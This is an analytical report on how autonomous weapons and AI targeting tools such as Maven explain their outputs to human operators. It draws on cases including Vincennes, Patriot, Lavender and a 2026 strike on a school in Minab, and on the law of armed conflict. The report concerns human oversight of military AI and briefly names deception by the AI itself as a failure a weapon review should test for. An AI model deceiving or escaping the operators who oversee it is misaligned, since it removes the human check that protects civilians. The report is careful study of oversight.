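# Explaining an autonomous weapon's recommendations and actions to its operators

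## The operator's job and the terms used to describe it

Armed forces use software to find and rank targets, and some weapons can carry out an attack after activation with no further human decision. People remain in charge of these machines in different ways: an officer approves a strike that software has proposed, a ship's crew watches a defensive system and can halt it, and a commander decides where and for how long to release a weapon. This report calls all of them operators, including a commander who acts on a machine's output without touching its controls. A machine's account is whatever it shows operators, during the action or afterwards, about why it recommends or does something. Operators often have little other information for judging whether the machine is right, and they may have only seconds to decide.

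Research on such accounts comes largely from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and from explainable AI. Wood (2024), a philosopher who writes on military AI, adopts a description of explainable AI as work on making artificial systems understandable to the people with a stake in them.

### Weapons that attack and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. This definition closely follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American armed forces. Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, but it may still find, track and identify objects, bring them to the operator's attention and time the shot.

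A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover targeting software that is separate from any weapon, even if that software determines nearly everything the operator sees. This boundary is becoming harder to draw. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that in the war in Iran AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after the firing of a weapon. He adds that nobody has settled how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps in a row.

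Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ greatly in law, but the difference is smaller than it looks for the person in charge. A decision-support system may have reduced thousands of objects to a handful before the operator sees any of them, and an autonomous weapon makes the final selection as well. With either system, the operator is responsible for a result based on processing he or she did not do and cannot repeat in the time available, and must decide whether to accept it in these conditions. Hudson (2026) argues in the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that a person who sees only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising meaningful independent judgment. That seems right, although a decision-support system at least gives the operator a chance to look at each case, while an autonomous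 weapon may require the operator to judge a whole class of cases in advance.

### Three arrangements of control

In the most familiar arrangement, no attack takes place unless the operator approves it. Military writers describe this operator as "in the loop". For each object displayed, the operator judges whether it is what the machine has labelled it, whether it is a lawful target, what harm an attack would do to civilians nearby, and whether to act now or wait. The operator does not judge the objects that the software discarded or ranked too low to display, and usually cannot.

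The operator may instead supervise, with the power to stop an attack ("on the loop"). The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Its directive treats one use separately, the defence of bases and crewed vessels against attacks too urgent or too numerous for ordinary handling. Under supervision, an attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so the operator has to notice in time if the system is not behaving as expected. People do this badly over long periods. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, calls the expectation of sustained vigilance unreasonable. One expert she interviewed described control centres where nothing happens for a long time and then something suddenly does,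 and said that the operator struggles to make sense of it however good the display is.

Under the remaining arrangement, a commander sets limits beforehand and then lets the weapon run. The limits can cover the types of target, the area, the duration and the tasks the weapon may perform. The commander may be unable to intervene after launch, and hours or weeks can pass between activation and the use of force. The commander therefore makes almost all of the judgments in advance, by predicting what will be in the area during that period and how the weapon will respond to it.

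Tan gives a case that shows how such a forecast can fail. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered to find cover, so the target no longer exists in the form the commander approved. The directive accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group and rejects a general class, such as one model of tank. It does not settle what happens when the group dissolves, including whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

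Real systems mix these arrangements, and some switch between them. A system's category can also depend as much on how it is used as on how it is built. The directive counts a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if its users follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. Poor training can have the opposite effect. Matthew Johnson, a researcher whom Puscas interviewed, used the phrase "fully autonomous by neglect" for a system whose operators are too poorly trained to override it.

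### Situation awareness

An operator needs a reasonable grasp of the situation to make a sound decision. The standard account of this grasp, called situation awareness, comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who first formally defined it in 1988 and later divided it into three levels. Puscas illustrates these levels with a tactical commander.

1. *Perception* is knowing what is present. The commander knows the location, type and capabilities of the enemy and friendly forces in an area.
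2. *Comprehension* is knowing what it means for one's own aims. The commander sees how the appearance of a certain number of enemy aircraft in that area bears on the mission.
3. *Projection* is knowing what will probably happen next. From the aircraft's presence and its actions so far, the commander expects it to attack in a certain way and at a certain place, and can choose a response.

Each level depends on the one below it, but a display can support one level without supporting the others. A map full of accurate symbols helps the operator a good deal with perception but may not help with projection at all.

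An operator also needs situation awareness of the machine itself, which means perceiving what mode it is in, understanding what its actions are meant to achieve, and anticipating what it will do next. According to Puscas, good situation awareness also helps an operator recognise when events have moved beyond what the automation can handle. To recognise this, the operator draws on a mental model, a picture of how the system works and when it fails, which must be formed before the engagement begins.

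Critics have argued that the concept of situation awareness can be used circularly, when an operator's error is blamed on lost awareness and the error is then taken as proof of the loss. This criticism applies to accident reports, but much less to experiments that measure awareness separately, for instance by asking operators during a task what they see and what they expect, and then compare the answers with their decisions.

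### Why a learned model is hard to read

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that flags any aircraft that is inside a declared zone, closing on the ship and has not answered an identification query. When the flag appears, the operator can ask which conditions held and check each one against another source. If the query went out on the wrong frequency, a person can find the error because the rule includes a condition about the query. Each hand-written rule has a meaning that someone gave it, although the rules are not always clear and a few thousand of them interacting can be too complex for anyone to follow.

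A learned model starts as a network of numerical weights, often many millions of them. Its developers supply labelled examples, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. To classify a new image, the computer passes the pixel values through successive layers of multiplication and addition to produce a score. An engineer can print every number in that calculation, but working out what the numbers represent is a research task that nobody can perform at a console during an attack. The network may also have come to depend on something its developers never intended, such as the type of ground under the tanks in the training images. Such a model can do well in testing and then fail elsewhere; *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists misclassification under unfamiliar conditions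 among the risks of AI-powered weapons.

Some learned models are easy to read. A linear model computes a weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a measured quantity, such as speed, and each w is the weight that training has assigned to it. The contribution of speed to the score is simply its weight times its value, and an operator could see at a glance that speed accounted for most of a particular alarm. Puscas describes such "glass box" models as far less powerful than the opaque kind, which is the usual reason for putting up with opacity. How much power a designer gives up depends on the task. The loss is heavy for images and video and can be slight for a short table of measurements.

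A system that keeps learning after delivery will learn different things in the field from what it learned in training, so an operator's mental model of it can go out of date.

### Transparency, explanation, interpretability and predictability

Writers often use these words interchangeably, which causes trouble when one of them appears in a requirement. A system might, for example, watch a road through a drone's camera and mark one truck as a rocket launcher.

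*Transparency* is the live display of what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. For example, the screen might show that the system is following a truck, is relying on the infrared camera alone, and expects to lose sight of the truck behind a ridge in 20 seconds.

An *explanation* is an account of why the system produced one particular output. It might show why the system marked a truck as a launcher, perhaps by highlighting the shape behind the cab. Puscas treats explanation as backward-looking and considers live transparency arguably more valuable during an operation, but notes that explanations can improve an operator's mental model when there is time to study them. A clear explanation can still be wrong. For example, the highlighted shape misleads the operator if the system actually responded to the truck's position beside a known launch site. *Faithfulness* is the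 degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs in general. The linear model above is highly interpretable. Definitions differ, and Puscas's, which depends on whether a person can predict an outcome, is close to the definition of the next term.

*Predictability* is the degree to which a person can say beforehand what the system will do. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) pairs it with understandability, holding that an AI system should do what people expect and for reasons they can follow. A system can have one without the other. An opaque classifier may behave so consistently across thousands of trials in desert terrain that its users can predict it there without understanding it. A short list of rules may be easy to understand and still produce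 surprises, because its inputs depend on what the enemy does. Evidence about how a weapon behaves in similar places can help a commander decide what limits to set and whether to release it, whereas an explanation given after the strike comes too late for that decision.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. An operator may accept the label "launcher" when the video shows a water tanker, or may overlook a real launcher because the system did not draw a box around it. The second error is harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts a check.

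According to the automation conundrum, which Puscas takes from Endsley's work, the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and to take over successfully when it fails. Operators who have seen a system work for months have good reason to trust it, but they have also had little practice in handling its failures.

The opposite error is unwarranted distrust. After a run of false alarms, an operator may dismiss a correct warning or switch the system off. In air defence, the people the system protects can die as a result. In targeting, the operator may ignore a correct alert that civilians have entered the area.

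Operators should aim for appropriate reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps them tell the two apart. Simply trusting the system more or less is not a sensible goal. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. An operator who accepts them all approves 10 mistakes. Another operator, who has heard about automation bias and rejects 10 at random, will on average stop one mistake, reject nine correct recommendations and still approve nine wrong ones.

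### How widely armed forces use these tools

Public information about autonomous weapons is thin. Tan wrote in July 2026 that the natural reading of US policy is that the armed forces do not currently authorise the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons. He knew of no contrary reports, but also of no direct official statement. The definitions may change, since the Pentagon was then reviewing the directive. The Pentagon is also reorganising the military's scattered drone efforts under a new headquarters, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

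Decision-support systems are already in mass use. The best documented is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard was pursuing it as of November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). These totals don't show how many people approve strikes, because Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) recounts press reports from late 2023 that Israel was also using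 such a system, called Habsora, to identify targets in Gaza.

The pace of the Iran campaign better shows what operators now face. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told the conference that Harper covered that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, roughly 340 a day. Hudson, drawing on Reuters, gives 13,500 strikes and writes that Maven supported almost all of them. The officials in Harper's report gave no figures for how long operators spent on each target or how often they rejected a recommendation. When Hudson wrote, the Pentagon had not disclosed what part AI played in the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

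## Cases in which operators misread or could not check the machine

Some failures are much better documented than others. Official investigators had recordings and witnesses for the Iranian airliner that an American cruiser shot down in 1988 and the friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. Outsiders studying the use of targeting software in Gaza and two episodes in the 2026 war with Iran still depend mostly on brief official statements and on journalists whose sources are often anonymous.

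### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and controlled the missiles, but the crew had to judge what the aircraft was and whether to fire.

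*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the report of the official inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares data tapes from the USS Vincennes with the crew's testimony. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route and sending a Mode III transponder code, the kind airliners use. Members of the crew had reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One had also reported a Mode II code, which only military aircraft send and which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

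The military code probably came from another aircraft. To read an aircraft's transponder, a crew member had to place a marker called a range gate over the aircraft. The gate set the distance from which the equipment accepted replies. Fogarty found that the gate had stayed over Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, after the airliner took off from there. The equipment may therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and nothing shown next to the code would have warned the crew.

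Altitude was also hard to read. The large displays in front of the captain did not show it. The smaller consoles showed only its current value, so a crew member had to remember earlier values to know whether the aircraft was climbing. Some later analysts add that the system had changed the airliner's track number and that the old number had passed to another aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen accurate data for that other aircraft.

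Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Fogarty attributed the false reports to stress and to an unconscious tendency to fit the data to an expected attack. A simple arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would have contradicted what the captain was hearing, and seems the change most likely to have helped. It might still not have been enough, because the captain had less than four minutes between first treating the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire, he was in a gun battle, and the aircraft had not answered his radio warnings. The US Navy later developed displays meant to support such decisions.

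### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in incidents that began with software errors. Patriot is a ground-based system that sorts radar tracks into categories, including aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

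The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its Tornado inquiry describes how the battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track's transponder, got no answer, and had about one minute to decide. They fired, believing they were defending themselves. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because its developers had based them on missiles available worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew also lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft nearby. The investigators judged that the software would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had held fire a little longer.

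In the case of the F/A-18, the software showed the crews a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander then ordered the launchers to a ready state without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched. By this account, the operators misjudged both the system's mode and its target.

In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that identification by transponder had performed poorly, that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Such a procedure suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in airspace watched by some 60 Patriot units. The task force estimated that the units had millions of chances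 to observe a friendly aircraft, so that even a very rare error was likely to happen.

Some invented numbers make the point clearer. If Patriot units observe friendly aircraft two million times and the software mistakes one in 100,000 of them for a missile, it produces 20 false alarms. If the enemy fires five missiles and the software detects them all, the operators see 25 alarms, and the share that is real is

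5 ÷ (5 + 20) = 20%.

An operator who knows only that the software correctly identifies friendly aircraft 99.999% of the time will badly overestimate the chance that any given alarm is real. The Patriot crews saw only a symbol, with no accuracy figure.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the classification errors should not have surprised anyone, because they had already appeared in tests. He thinks the army treated supervising an automated system as easy work and prepared its crews accordingly. His remedies rely heavily on training.

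A better explanation of the label could probably have saved the Tornado, but only if it had told the crew how well the track also fitted a friendly aircraft coming in to land, and how unlikely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was in the first place. A plain explanation might have listed just the track's speed, descent and course towards the battery, which would have been true but would have made the crew more confident in the label.

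### Lavender, 2023–24

No official inquiry into Lavender comparable to Fogarty's has been made public. The main source is *'Lavender'* (2024), an article by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, for which he interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender marked people as targets, according to Abraham, whereas Israel's Habsora software proposes buildings.

Abraham's sources described a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. The officers believed the list was good enough to act on. They said staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names, found about 90% correct, and then received approval to use the list widely. One officer said the human role was often no more than a "rubber stamp", and reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm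 that the target was a man.

According to this account, the officers were not required to look at the intelligence behind a score or ask why the machine had produced it. Abraham's sources said the software sometimes marked people who shared a name or nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake, and checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among them.

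The Israeli military rejected this description in a statement that the *Guardian* published in April 2024. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called the tool a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. The statement does not by itself refute the 20-second claim, because officers under pressure could neglect a check they are required to make. Abraham's account, however, depends on a handful of people whom outsiders cannot question.

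Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, treats the affair as a possible case of overreliance that led to civilian deaths. If Abraham's sources are right, displaying the reason for each score would have helped. An officer could have questioned a score that depended mostly on a phone number last linked to a militant two years earlier. But nobody reads an explanation properly in 20 seconds, and an officer with no duty to read it may not try, so better explanations would have changed little without a different rule about checking.

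### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, identifies it as a Tomahawk cruise missile and cites UN and Iranian officials as saying it killed at least 168 people. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts 120 schoolchildren among the 157 dead.

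The United States had not formally accepted responsibility by late September, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary assessment by his command found that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been in civilian use.

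Only press reports describe what the targeting staff saw. Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site as a target, and that military databases still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. No testimony from the people who approved the strike is public, but the database entry suggests that they believed they were attacking a naval base. The real base was less than 100 yards away. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school was walled off from the base at some time between 2013 and 2016. The entry had therefore been wrong for at least nine years.

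Somebody may have noticed that the site was a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* report that the military had missed a note identifying it as one. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blame people. Even if both reports are right about the facts, the software could still have contributed to the failure, because a recommendation based on an old entry looks the same on screen as one based on a fresh entry unless the display includes the date.

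Image recognition probably had little to do with the deaths at Minab. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, and they don't measure whether a database describes a building correctly. The building at Minab stood exactly where the database placed it. The children would still have died if the software had located it perfectly and explained truthfully that it matched a listed military facility.

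A better explanation seems more likely to have changed the outcome here than in the other cases. If the recommendation had appeared with the date an analyst last verified the entry, the staff would have had a reason to look again. A notice that the entry conflicted with a public map would have given them a stronger reason. This assumes that someone had time to look and that Maven did not already display the date.

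The Pentagon's own findings could settle both points, but it has not published them. It began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. CNN reported that the military had put off a related review of the intelligence, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes described AI's role as unresolved, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released them by early December.

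### Changes to Maven after Minab

Bloomberg reported on 22 September 2026 that the military had modified its targeting software because of the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises the dozens of changes. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir altered the software to reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source intelligence on civilian activity around targets and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

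These changes fit the reported cause well. A flag can catch a stale entry only if the software compares the entry with at least one source that did not copy it, such as a recent image or a commercial map. The open-source material may therefore matter more than the flag.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. It also cannot correct the authoritative databases it draws from. When an analyst rejects a flagged target, the database entry may stay uncorrected, and the same mistake could reappear in another plan or system. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or incorrect intelligence could lead to deadly errors.

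Flags may also lead operators to treat an unflagged target as verified, which is a form of automation bias. Whether this happens depends on how many bad entries the flags catch and how many false warnings they raise. The military has not published either number, or any test of whether analysts using the new version make better decisions.

### The false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people. US officials have neither confirmed nor denied it. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately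 respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts how an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was carrying.

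The analyst apparently accepted a chatbot's answer, which reached the commanders in an ordinary intelligence report, and they took it for ordinary intelligence work. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and called off the operation.

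The commanders did not have the claim's provenance, meaning the sources and processing steps behind it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to tell colleagues where their data came from and how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data comes from. Using AI again to format the first answer could make this worse by removing any remaining signs of uncertainty.

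The officials who eventually caught the error did so by checking the intelligence behind the report. The report could easily have marked the cargo claim as a chatbot's inference and put the relevant lines of the manifest beside it. The first commander to read it could then have made the same check and stopped the error earlier. Nobody has said publicly what prompted the officials to look again, so it is impossible to know how much luck was involved. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before. Schuler notes that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

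### Sorting the failures

The five cases involve five kinds of failure, and most cases involve more than one. The entries for Lavender depend on Abraham's sources being right.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Where it occurred | Information that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread display | The data are correct, but a person reads them wrongly or attaches them to the wrong object | Vincennes | Direction of change; the place a signal came from |
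| Wrong classification | The software or chatbot gives something the wrong label | Patriot; the Chinese ship; Lavender | The evidence for the label and for its closest rival |
| Stale data | An entry was once true and no longer is | Minab; Lavender, in the case of phones that had changed hands | Date of last verification; conflicts with newer sources |
| Hidden uncertainty | Grounds for doubt exist but do not reach the person who decides | The Chinese ship; Patriot; Lavender | Error rates in similar conditions; which statements are inferences |
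| No time to check | The person could have found the error but had to act first | Patriot; Vincennes; Lavender; possibly Minab | Little, unless it arrives earlier |

An investigator can sort a new case by following the information from its source to the decision. If the stored facts were out of date, the data were stale. If the facts were right but the software drew a false conclusion from them, it misclassified. If the conclusion was doubtful but the screen did not show the doubt, the uncertainty was hidden. If everything on the screen was right and the operator still got it wrong, the operator misread the display. The order matters because fixing a later step does not correct an earlier error. A clearer altitude display might have saved Flight 655, but even with a clearer picture of the building in Minab, operators would still have taken it for a naval base.

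Lack of time has no single place in this chain, because it makes each of the other failures harder to catch. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. It cites former officials who say that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets long before. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper answering such worries by saying that a human always makes the final decision. He also said that the same tools had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. Both statements may well be true, but the people who approved the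 Minab strike were presumably making a final decision too, and nobody outside the investigation knows whether they had time to check the date on the entry.

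## What law and military policy require operators to understand

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, whether or not software helped them choose the target. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) points out that the US Department of Defense's law-of-war manual places these duties on persons, not on weapons. The treaty rules on attacks do not mention AI or explanations, so what operators must understand about a machine depends on what the law requires them to decide.

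### Three duties in an attack

The fullest statement of the rules is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts the core of the three duties below as customary law.

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An operator who reads "military facility, 94%" has to know what the figure measures. It bears directly on the legal test only if it measures how likely it is that armed forces use the building now. It could instead measure how well an image matches a type of building or how well the coordinates match a database entry.

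The Protocol requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a school or a house is in civilian use. The Pentagon revised its manual in 2023 to include a similar presumption, which applies unless the available information indicates a military objective. Such a rule protects people only if someone who can act on the doubt knows about it. If the staff who approved the Minab strike saw a database entry with no date and no conflicting source, they had little reason to apply the presumption.

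*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No formula converts one into the other, so a person has to weigh them, and has to know what any estimate from the software is based on. Suppose a screen shows five expected civilian deaths from an attack on a building. This could mean that about five civilians are almost certainly inside, or that the building is probably empty but has a one-in-ten chance of holding 50 (0.1 × 50 = 5). In the second case, another look at the building might show whether anyone is there.

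*Precautions* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the harm excessive. Operators therefore need to know what the machine has already checked, what it compared the information with, and how to stop the attack. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, which depends partly on equipment. An analyst can quickly check a verification date if it is on the screen, but may have no time to request it from another agency. A state that buys software that doesn't show the date makes it harder for its analysts to carry out this duty, and its claim that a check was not feasible deserves some suspicion.

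A commander who releases an autonomous weapon in advance has the same duties.

### Legal review of weapons that learn

Article 36 of the Protocol requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States also reviews new weapons, as a matter of policy. According to Salmanowitz, the reviewer asks whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a lawful target or control its effects, and whether it is likely to cause unnecessary suffering. She notes that many experts, including those at the Pentagon, don't consider autonomous weapons unlawful in themselves. The conditions under which the reviewer approves their use are therefore important.

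An opaque model makes those conditions difficult to set. A reviewer can measure how far a shell's fragments travel and expect the next shell from the same factory to behave alike. A learned model's behaviour depends on its inputs, and testers can try only a sample of them. Even a perfect score on that sample leaves room for error. A system that makes a mistake once in 100 cases has about a one-in-20 chance of passing 300 independent trials without any mistake:

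(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

At the Iran campaign's pace of roughly 340 strikes a day, that error rate would produce more than three mistakes daily. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those in the field, and that assumption is often the weakest part of the evidence.

A weapon review normally covers only the intended circumstances of use. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a set of ten questions about unexplained AI, that for AI these circumstances must include the data and the task. Testers would have to reproduce the kind, sources and quantity of data the system will receive and the instructions its users will give it. They would also have to establish whether the system reliably warns its operator when hacking, corrupted software, bias or deception by the AI itself stops it from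 working as designed. Such a warning would not catch every error, because a system that works as designed can still perform a task incorrectly.

Boothby also asks what happens when several AI systems contribute to one output. A reviewer might understand every component and still be unable to explain the combined result. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) raises the related problem of deciding what to review. UN experts now describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", and in a network the components that find, validate and attack a target can change from one engagement to the next. Sari suggests that assets that are not themselves weapons could need legal review because they may contribute to such an attack. It is unclear whether the experts intended this.

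Boothby holds that commanders are entitled to assume that the systems their state issues are lawful, within the limits set by the review and the instructions for use. This is sensible, since a brigade commander can't repeat a laboratory's work. But the people using the system then have to know those limits. If a reviewer approved a classifier only for open desert, an operator who doesn't know this may use it in a town and wrongly believe the review covers the attack.

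### Does the law require an explanation?

Lawyers who agree that an operator needs grounds for relying on a machine may still disagree about whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain how the machine reaches its answers. Boothby asks whether an attack process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcomes, and whether tests can substitute for an explanation.

The best argument for requiring one starts from his observation that a system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. The model that learned to recognise the ground under the tanks would pass any test that used similar pictures. A faithful explanation could reveal the mistake before the terrain changed. Salmanowitz similarly argues that explainable AI would show testers which cues a weapon relies on to tell civilians from combatants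 and where that ability ends, though it would not improve the ability itself.

The duty to verify also applies to each particular target. According to Abraham's sources, a sample of Lavender's names was found to be 90% accurate, but officers could not use that figure to identify which names were wrong. When an attack goes wrong, investigators need to know why. Boothby accepts that people make mistakes too, but thinks that others can usually identify and learn from them, whereas it may be impossible to establish in time what went wrong inside an AI system.

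Those who think a reasonable belief is enough can cite how courts have judged commanders. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because it judged his decision by how the situation had appeared to him at the time. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected from an attack. Neither test requires a commander to explain how an instrument works, and soldiers have long relied on radar, informants and sniffer dogs whose inner workings they could not describe.

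An explanation requirement could also harm civilians. Suppose an opaque system wrongly labels a civilian object as military in 10 of 1,000 cases and a readable one does so in 30. A rule that allowed only the readable system would lead to more errors unless operators used its explanations to catch at least 20 of those 30. Boothby's contrast between human and machine error is also less clear than it seems. The crew of the USS Vincennes sincerely misreported what their displays had shown, and investigators discovered this from the machine's recordings.

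The reasonable-belief view fits existing law better, but a single accuracy figure will rarely be enough to make a belief reasonable. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 based on recent data and 100 on old data. If 890 of the first group and 60 of the second are right, the system is 95% accurate overall. An operator who knows only that figure would dangerously overestimate the accuracy of recommendations based on old data, which is 60%. To form a reasonable belief about a recommendation, the operator needs to know the age of the data behind it and the system's results in comparable cases, but not how the model works internally.

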